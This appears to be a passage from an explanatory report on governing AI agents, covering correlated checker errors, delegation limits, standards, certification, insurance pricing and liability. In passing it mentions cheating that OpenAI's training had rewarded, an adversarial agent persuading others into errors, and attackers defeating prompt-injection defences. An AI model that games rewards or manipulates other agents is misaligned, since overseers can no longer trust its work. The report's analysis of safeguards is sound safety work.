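If b is 5% and each checker still misses 10% overall, q is about 5.3%. Together, the three checkers miss 5.01%, almost all of it in the blind spot. Two checkers would miss 5.26%, so the third adds little. Even if b is only 1%, the three together miss 1.07%, more than ten times the rate for independent checkers.

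The checkers are likely to share errors. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would match only a third of the time. But the 60% can't be used as b, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. To estimate b, the retailer could plant 300 wrong refunds and count how many get past all three checkers. Probably none would get through if the checkers were independent, and about 30 would if they were identical.

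The rule for combining the checkers' verdicts also matters. If a refund goes ahead unless at least two of the three checkers object, even independent checkers will miss 2.8% of wrong refunds. Stopping a refund on any objection catches more wrong refunds but also creates more false alarms. If each checker independently objects to 5% of the 1,960 correct refunds, clerks will get about 280 false alarms a week, compared with 14 under the majority rule.

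Using models from different developers should reduce shared errors, but it doesn't always prevent them. The agents in AI Village came from several companies, and the false list still spread. Checkers should also reach their verdicts before seeing one another's. In debate experiments that Reid and colleagues cite, a single persuasive adversarial agent lowered a group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. A price lookup in ordinary code is often a better second check than another model because it can't be persuaded.

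### Limiting the chain

A limit on depth restricts how many times agents can pass a job on. If each agent can start three others, three levels of delegation can produce 39 sub-agents (3 + 9 + 27) and five levels can produce 363. Each handover can also distort the instructions. If the chance of changing the meaning is 5% each time, only about 77% of jobs will go through five handovers unchanged. The company should also cap the total number of agents, because one agent could start hundreds without adding a second level.

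Authority should only narrow as a job passes from one agent to the next. An agent investigating why sales fell in March might have access to sales, prices and staff rotas. If it starts a sub-agent to study prices, the sub-agent should be able to read only prices. Checking authority again before each sensitive action, as the retailer's tools already do, would have stopped the server purchase.

An agent that can spend money has to share one budget with its sub-agents, and the payment system has to enforce it. Otherwise, an agent with a $500 limit could start ten sub-agents with $500 limits of their own, which together could spend $5,000. Narrowing each permission separately wouldn't prevent this, because each sub-agent's limit is no higher than its parent's.

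Giving each agent its own context (the text it works from) keeps one customer's information out of another's job. Each context contains only what the agent's task requires, and agents pass information to each other on a fixed form instead of in free text. An empty field shows the receiving agent what it still has to ask. The drawback is that no agent sees the whole job, so someone has to check the final result against the original request.

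The evidence for these practices is uneven:

| Practice | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Caps on agents and their actions | Partly tested. Action limits ended Microsoft's relay attack, but too late to protect the data. |
| Limits on depth | The case rests on arithmetic like that above, not on a trial. |
| Authority that only narrows | Recommended. It follows from least privilege, but Reid and colleagues offer it without test results. |
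| Separate contexts | Researchers have measured the problem more than the remedy. In one study, models leaked private details in roughly 40% of summaries of meetings with several parties, despite instructions not to. |
| One party answerable for the chain | Recommended. It is a management decision and would be hard to test in a laboratory. |

Within one company, one person should be responsible for the result of the whole chain, even though each agent has its own owner. At the retailer, the head of customer service could be responsible for everything a customer receives after a complaint. That person would have a reason to notice the $100 lamp, which the owners of the three agents would each consider someone else's responsibility.

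When agents belong to different companies, no one can control all of them, and the law on who must pay for a loss may be unsettled. The companies can still agree in advance which of them will deal with the customer, lead the investigation and stop the exchange if something goes wrong. A customer who loses money then has a company to contact, even if the investigators never work out which agent was at fault.

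## Turning good practice into standards, certificates, insurance and law

The retailer could adopt every safeguard described so far and still have no quick way to prove it to a customer or an insurer. It would also break no law written for agents if it ignored most of them. Governments, auditors and insurers are trying to fix both problems by turning good practice into rules and checking compliance.

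### Who wrote the main texts and who has to follow them

Of the seven most prominent sets of guidance and rules, only the EU AI Act carries fines, and its rules on logs and oversight don't apply yet.

| Text | Author | Addressed to | Legal force | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus | An international group of researchers, companies and officials | Developers, deployers and policymakers | None | Published July 2026 |
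| Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI | IMDA | Organisations that deploy agents | Voluntary | Version 1.5, May 2026; open to revision |
| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | Six national cyber agencies | Governments, critical infrastructure and industry | Advice | Published May 2026 |
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | OWASP, a non-profit software security group | Developers and security teams | None | Published December 2025 |
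| AI Agent Standards Initiative | CAISI, part of NIST | Standards bodies, developers and companies | Voluntary | Ten design principles published; practice guide still to come |
| China's 2026 measures | Cyberspace Administration, industry ministry and standards committees | Developers and deployers | Policy opinion, security advice and draft standards | Opinion issued May 2026; standards in drafting |
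| EU AI Act, rules on logs and oversight | European Union | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Binding, with fines | In law, but postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |

Singapore's framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*). A company can't be punished for ignoring the framework, but it can still be liable for the harm that follows. IMDA revised the framework four months after launching it, drawing on feedback from more than 60 companies (MLex, *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit*, 2026). The new version adds case studies on subjects including third-party agents and automation bias (Baker McKenzie, 2026). IMDA is also developing guidelines for testing agents.

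CISA (2026), one of two US agencies that co-wrote the six-agency guidance, released it on May 1. The guidance ends with a statement that the agencies accept no liability for losses that result from relying on it. Such disclaimers are normal in government advice, but this one means that following the guidance does not by itself give a company legal protection.

NIST launched its initiative in February 2026 with three priorities: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. It hasn't yet produced a standard that a company could be tested against. So far it has collected comments on agent security, announced listening sessions on what keeps companies from adopting AI, and published the work on identity and tokens covered earlier, including the ten principles that Booth set out in October. The original proposal for the identity work left out systems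 that only generate text or look up documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards*.

China's measures are the most varied. Bengio and colleagues describe a May 2026 opinion from the Cyberspace Administration that calls for a central platform for looking up an agent's developer, capabilities and compliance certificates. The industry ministry has advised companies not to run agents with administrator rights. One standards committee is drafting a basic safety specification for agents, and another is drafting standards for identity codes. If China made registration compulsory, the platform could affect companies more than any of the voluntary texts, because an unregistered agent would be easy to identify.

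The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically (Article 12) and to let people oversee, override and stop them (Article 14). These duties now start on December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as sorting job applicants, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Refunds aren't on the list, so the retailer's agent would probably fall outside both articles even after 2027.

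### The ten principles and where the texts agree

Bengio and colleagues organise the safeguards into ten principles and compare them with official guidance. The table lists only clear examples of agreement, so a body that isn't named beside a principle doesn't necessarily reject it.

| Principle | What it asks for | Who calls for it | Nearest EU AI Act rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Only the access the task needs | Singapore, six agencies, NIST, China, OWASP | None specific |
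| Traceable identity | Proof of which agent acted, and for whom | Singapore, six agencies, NIST, China | Article 13, indirectly |
| Auditability | Records that let others reconstruct events | Six agencies, NIST, China | Article 12 |
| Validated deployment | Tests and release conditions that match the agent's autonomy | Singapore, six agencies, NIST, China | Article 60, on real-world tests |
| Adversarial resilience | The ability to withstand attacks and recover | Six agencies, NIST, China, OWASP | Article 15 |
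| Multi-agent stability | Protection from failures that arise between agents | Singapore, six agencies, China, OWASP | None specific |
| Runtime assurance | Checks that the agent still behaves as approved | Singapore, six agencies, China | Articles 15 and 72 |
| Interruptibility | A way to pause, stop and reverse the agent | Singapore, six agencies, China | Article 14 |
| Legibility | Decisions that people can understand | Six agencies, NIST, China | Articles 13 and 86 |
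| Human oversight | Human decisions at the riskiest points | Singapore, six agencies, NIST | Article 14 |

The bodies agree on principles much more than on details. All of them want human oversight, but none tells the retailer how many refunds a clerk may approve in an hour. The six agencies want companies to limit agents to low-risk work, but Singapore does not require this. Two companies could both claim to follow all ten principles, yet one could run an agent that the other would consider reckless.

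Bengio and colleagues call their findings exploratory, and the practices for multi-agent systems and supply chains are the least settled. Their report also excludes some problems, including agents that work as built but pursue the wrong goals. This exclusion seems to cover the cheating that OpenAI's training had rewarded before the Hugging Face breach.

### What agreement among the texts proves

When several sources have independently adopted or recommended a safeguard, Bengio and colleagues treat this as a sign of convergence that can guide practitioners. Agreement of this kind is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sources are not very independent:

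- Bengio and colleagues took their starting list of hazards from a Chinese standards committee, the six agencies and OWASP, then cited the committee and the agencies as support for the principles that address those hazards.
- The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners refer readers to OWASP, NIST and MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. An employee of MITRE co-wrote NIST's ten principles for agent identity.
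- IMDA staff helped to write and run the Singapore report, which cites IMDA's own framework in support of six of its ten principles.
- People from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft contributed to the report, which uses those companies' practices as examples.

None of this is improper, since the people who know most about agents often work together. But it affects how much each extra endorsement should count. Suppose half of all proposed safeguards work, and that a careful body recommends 80% of those that work and 40% of those that don't. After k independent recommendations, the odds that a safeguard works are:

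odds = (0.5 / 0.5) × (0.8 / 0.4)^k = 2^k

In an invented example, if one recommendation gives odds of 2 to 1 (a probability of 67%), four independent recommendations give odds of 16 to 1 (94%). If three of the four bodies copied the first, the probability stays at 67%. The real texts fall somewhere between copying and independence.

Almost every official body recommends human approval, but in the experiment on permission policies described earlier, people approved about 40% of the actions that went beyond an agent's task. The case for least privilege would be strong even if no official body had endorsed it, because anyone can test in a few minutes whether a payment system blocks refunds above $500.

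Agreement on requirements still saves money, even when nobody has measured how much harm they prevent. If Singapore, NIST and a large customer all want a tamper-evident log, the retailer can build one log instead of three. Bengio and colleagues list this kind of compatibility among their aims.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate turns guidance into something a buyer can ask for. Two of the main options work very differently.

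ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Under it, a company sets a policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses its risks, chooses controls and reviews the results. An outside auditor checks that the company does these things, usually in full every three years and more briefly each year in between. The standard covers the management system and sets no maximum failure rate for any product. In principle, the retailer could hold a certificate while running its refund agent without a payment cap, as long as it had recorded the risk and a manager had accepted it.

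The standard also predates most agents. Bengio and colleagues borrow its division of an AI system's life into design, testing and operation, but warn that such standards are written for systems with fairly clear boundaries between these stages. The boundaries are less clear for an agent that keeps changing after release as it saves notes and gains new tools.

AIUC-1 is a standard for agents themselves, introduced in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a US start-up founded to insure agents. It covers security, safety, reliability, data protection and accountability, and combines an audit of the applicant's controls with repeated technical tests of the agent. AIUC also arranges insurance for certified agents, so it has a reason to keep the tests strict, since certifying unsafe agents would lead to claims. But it also earns more if more companies pass, which gives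 it a reason to relax them. Which incentive is stronger will depend on whether AIUC or an outside insurer pays most of the claims.

Certification would change the retailer's behaviour mainly by setting deadlines. If an auditor is due in June, someone has a reason to check in May that the stop mechanism works and that January's temporary payment cap has expired. A useful certificate would name the exact model, harness and tools the auditor examined, and lapse when any of them changed substantially. Otherwise, if the developer replaced the model a month after the test, a one-year certificate would be out of date for its remaining eleven months.

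### Contracts that ask for evidence

Buyers don't need a certificate to demand good practice, because they can write it into the contract. Suppose the retailer buys its agent from an outside developer. It could require the developer to:

- provide the number of trials, the definition of a failure and the results for the exact agent on sale
- give 30 days' notice before changing the model
- report any serious incident involving the same agent at another customer within 24 hours
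- let the retailer keep its own copy of the logs
- list the software components inside the agent

The last item is called a software bill of materials. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using CISA's guidance on it when buying agents. If someone finds a flaw in a parcel-tracking connector, the retailer can check the list to learn within minutes whether its agent contains that connector.

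Contract terms can be more precise than a general standard, and the buyer can enforce them without waiting for a regulator. However, buyers need bargaining power to get them. A government department or a large bank can get all five terms, but a shop with two employees will probably have to accept the developer's standard contract or go without. This is one reason small buyers might benefit most from a shared standard.

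### Insurance

Insurers can influence how a company runs an agent before anything goes wrong, by charging more for a dangerous set-up or refusing to cover it.

Many ordinary business policies were written without AI in mind, so it was unclear whether they covered losses caused by AI. Insurers have started to clarify this, often by excluding such losses. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for some of its policies that would apply to almost any use of AI. A retailer's existing policy may therefore not cover losses caused by its refund agent, and the coverage may change at renewal.

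Other insurers sell cover designed for AI. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering policies through Lloyd's of London for claims that arise when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company links its cover to the AIUC-1 certificate.

The hard part is setting a price, because insurers have few past losses to work from. Bengio and colleagues say methods for pricing agent failures are still at an early stage. One cautious approach uses the same statistics as a clean test. The invented refund agent handles 2,000 requests a week, averaging $40 and never above $500 each. Suppose an insurer has watched 100 such agents for a year without seeing the kind of runaway described earlier. That is 5,200 weeks of operation, so the 95% upper limit on the weekly chance of a runaway is about 3/5,200, or 3% a year. The insurer can use this pessimistic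 figure until it knows more:

premium = yearly chance × loss per runaway / (1 − share kept for costs and profit)

| | No payment cap | $20,000 daily cap |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in one runaway | $1,000,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected loss per year at 3% | $30,000 | $600 |
| Premium if the insurer keeps 40% | $50,000 | $1,000 |
| Total loss if all 100 agents fail together | $100 million | $2 million |

The cap saves the retailer $49,000 a year in premiums, a more immediate reason to install it than written guidance. It also reduces the insurer's uncertainty about its losses. If the true chance of a runaway were 6% instead of 3%, the insurer would lose an extra $600 a year on an agent with a cap and an extra $30,000 on one without.

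The last row shows why insurers may still be reluctant. The calculation assumes that the agents fail independently, but if all 100 run on the same model, one faulty update could cause 100 runaways in the same week. The losses would equal 20 years of premiums, with or without the cap. An insurer can reduce this risk by limiting how many of its customers use any one model, setting a maximum total payout for a single cause, or passing part of the risk to other insurers. A year of clean records from agents on the same model is also weaker evidence of safety than 5,200 weeks of records from agents that fail independently.

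The retailer has to keep the promises it made when it bought the policy. If a manager raises the cap to $50,000 for Christmas and nobody tells the insurer, the insurer may refuse to pay. Insurance also makes little sense for the 40 wrong refunds the agent pays each week, because those losses are predictable and the insurer would add them to the premium.

### Who pays when an agent errs

When an agent wrongs a customer, the company that deployed it is usually the first to be held responsible. In 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight, although the airline's policy didn't allow this. Air Canada refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline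 to pay about C$800. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot rather than an agent that issues payments, but a retailer whose agent promises a refund should expect similar treatment.

The retailer can then try to recover its losses from whoever supplied the agent or the model. The outcome depends mostly on the contract, and software suppliers often limit their liability to the fees the customer paid over the past year. Under such a limit, a retailer that paid $12,000 in fees and lost $1 million to a runaway agent would still bear $988,000 of the loss.

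The EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives injured people another way to claim compensation. It applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and it expressly treats software as a product, including software that people use over the internet. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Suppose a home assistant agent deletes a family's photographs. The family could claim against the agent's developer, and also against the model developer if the model was the defective component.

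Two features of the directive could change what developers do. First, a court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses, which makes a good log valuable to an honest developer. Second, a court can presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. A company that breaks these rules will therefore find it harder to defend itself in court, in addition to facing any fines. Ignoring voluntary guidance doesn't trigger this presumption.

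The directive has large gaps. It covers death, injury, and damage to personal property or personal data, but only individuals can claim, and not for purely financial losses. The retailer couldn't use it to recover overpaid refunds. Nor could a customer claim merely because the agent disclosed an address, which is a matter for data protection law. The European Commission proposed a second directive to make it easier to sue over careless use of AI, but withdrew it in 2025, so those claims depend on each country's own rules.

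Voluntary guidance can matter in a negligence case. The judge asks whether the company took reasonable care, and published guidance is evidence of what a careful company would do. If every major text recommends a stop mechanism, a company that deployed an agent without one will struggle to explain why. A company can follow common practice and still be negligent. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), a US court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, although most tug companies didn't supply radios at the time.

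None of this guarantees compensation for victims, since a small deployer may have neither money nor insurance. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticises NIST's safety playbook for leaving victims exposed. Prevention and compensation need separate rules, and most of the 2026 texts deal only with prevention.

### The arguments over codifying

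Supporters of codifying these practices point to the time spent checking the same agent over and over. Suppose a developer sells an agent to 300 companies and each spends 40 hours vetting it, a total of 12,000 hours. If one shared audit took 1,000 hours and each buyer then needed only 10 hours to check its own set-up, the total would fall to 4,000. Opponents argue that most of an agent's risk comes from the permissions and data each buyer gives it, which a shared audit can't cover. That is a good reason to keep the buyer's own check, as the example does with its 10 hours. The audit saves time only if buyers trust it enough not to repeat it.

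A shared standard would also make products easier to compare. Developers often publish little about safety, as Staufer and colleagues found, and those that publish results define failure in different ways. A common reporting form would help even if it set no minimum score, because the retailer could see that one agent had been tested in 3,000 trials and another in 30.

The most direct argument for codifying good practice is that known methods would have prevented some incidents. Bengio and colleagues conclude from such incidents that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability. Critics answer that a rule can produce a document instead of a working control. A company could write a policy saying that test environments must be offline, file it for the auditor, and never check whether those environments can reach an outside address. Rules should therefore require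 a dated, recorded test result instead of a policy. This makes audits more expensive, but only this version of the rule would probably have prevented Anthropic's breaches.

Critics also point out that practices are still changing. IMDA revised its framework within four months, and attackers beat most of the twelve published defences against prompt injection that Nasr and colleagues tested. A law requiring one of the defences that failed would have made companies pay for it anyway, and might have discouraged them from trying something better. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe the relevant standards as immature, and advise companies to manage agents within their existing security frameworks instead of treating agent security as a separate discipline.

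This objection applies strongly to particular technical defences but only weakly to older principles. Security engineers recommended limited access, separate accounts and protected logs long before language models existed, and a new model is unlikely to make them obsolete. A rule can also require a result without prescribing the method, for example that a person must be able to stop the agent's payments within a minute. Rules about multi-agent systems or models' written reasoning are harder to justify now, because researchers still disagree about what works.

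Certification also costs small developers more per customer. If it costs $50,000 a year, a developer with 500 customers pays $100 per customer, while one with five pays $10,000. Large companies can also send more people to the meetings where standards are written. According to ExecutiveGov, the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group for technology companies, has urged policymakers to encourage industry-led standards, and NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* describes its work in similar terms. Industry experts know what is practical, but they have little reason to write a rule that their own products would fail.

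Supporters answer that small firms already spend money answering a different questionnaire from each customer, and that a standard can include a cheap basic level for low-risk agents. The basic level helps only if some buyers accept it.

Some of the people calling for standards would also earn money from them. Gekker and colleagues published a ranking in which more than 20 leaders and experts placed a risk management framework for agents tenth for importance and fourth for cost-effectiveness. The group discloses that several of its members work for Irregular, which sells security assessments and helped to design the study, and that another co-founded a company that sells tools for supervising agents. Independent reviewers checked whether these interests had influenced the recommendations. Irregular was also Anthropic's partner in the tests that accidentally reached three real organisations,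 so hiring a specialist assessor doesn't guarantee that someone will notice an open network connection.

### Whether certified organisations have fewer losses

The best argument for certification would be evidence that certified companies suffer less harm, but no such comparison appears to exist for agents because their certificates are too new. Individual cases show little. For example, Anthropic announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, more than a year before the first of its three breaches. However, the certificate may not have covered the tests involved in the breaches, and nobody knows how many incidents the company's management system prevented.

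Older computer security schemes offer some evidence. The UK's Cyber Essentials certificate requires five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, limited user access and protection against malicious software. The UK government reports that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. *Basic Cyber Hygiene* (Such and colleagues, 2019) checked the controls against 200 known weaknesses that attackers could exploit over the internet, and found that they fully or partly dealt with nearly all of these weaknesses.

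The 92% figure probably overstates what the certificate itself achieves, because careful organisations are more likely to apply for one. Suppose that careful organisations make a claim in 1% of years and careless ones in 5%, and that the certificate has no effect at all. If 90% of certified organisations are careful but only 30% of the others are, the claim rates will be:

certified: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%

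uncertified: 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 5% = 3.8%

The certified group would make 63% fewer claims even though the certificate did nothing. Such selection could explain a 92% gap only if careless organisations made claims at least 12.5 times as often as careful ones and the certificate separated the two groups almost perfectly. The controls therefore probably account for some of the difference, particularly since the laboratory evidence also supports this. However, the result is specific to five concrete technical controls and gives much less support to certificates for management systems.

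A company certified as secure can still be breached, as happened with payment cards at the US retailer Target. Assessors certified in September 2013 that Target met the card industry's security standard. About two months later, attackers who had stolen a heating and cooling contractor's login began taking the details of some 40 million cards. Defenders of the standard cite Verizon, whose investigators reported for years that none of the breached companies they examined had been fully compliant at the time of the breach. But investigators can nearly always find some lapse after a breach, and they don't search other companies as carefully.

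A proper study of whether certification reduces incidents involving agents would need many companies. Suppose 5% of uncertified deployers have a serious incident each year and certification cuts this to 2.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need to follow about 900 certified and 900 uncertified companies for a year. They would also need to account for differences between companies that seek certification and those that don't, for example by offering free certification to companies chosen at random from a waiting list. Insurers could help because they know which of their customers have certificates, what controls they use and how much they claim. A regulator or government buyer could ask insurers to publish those figures before making any certificate compulsory.
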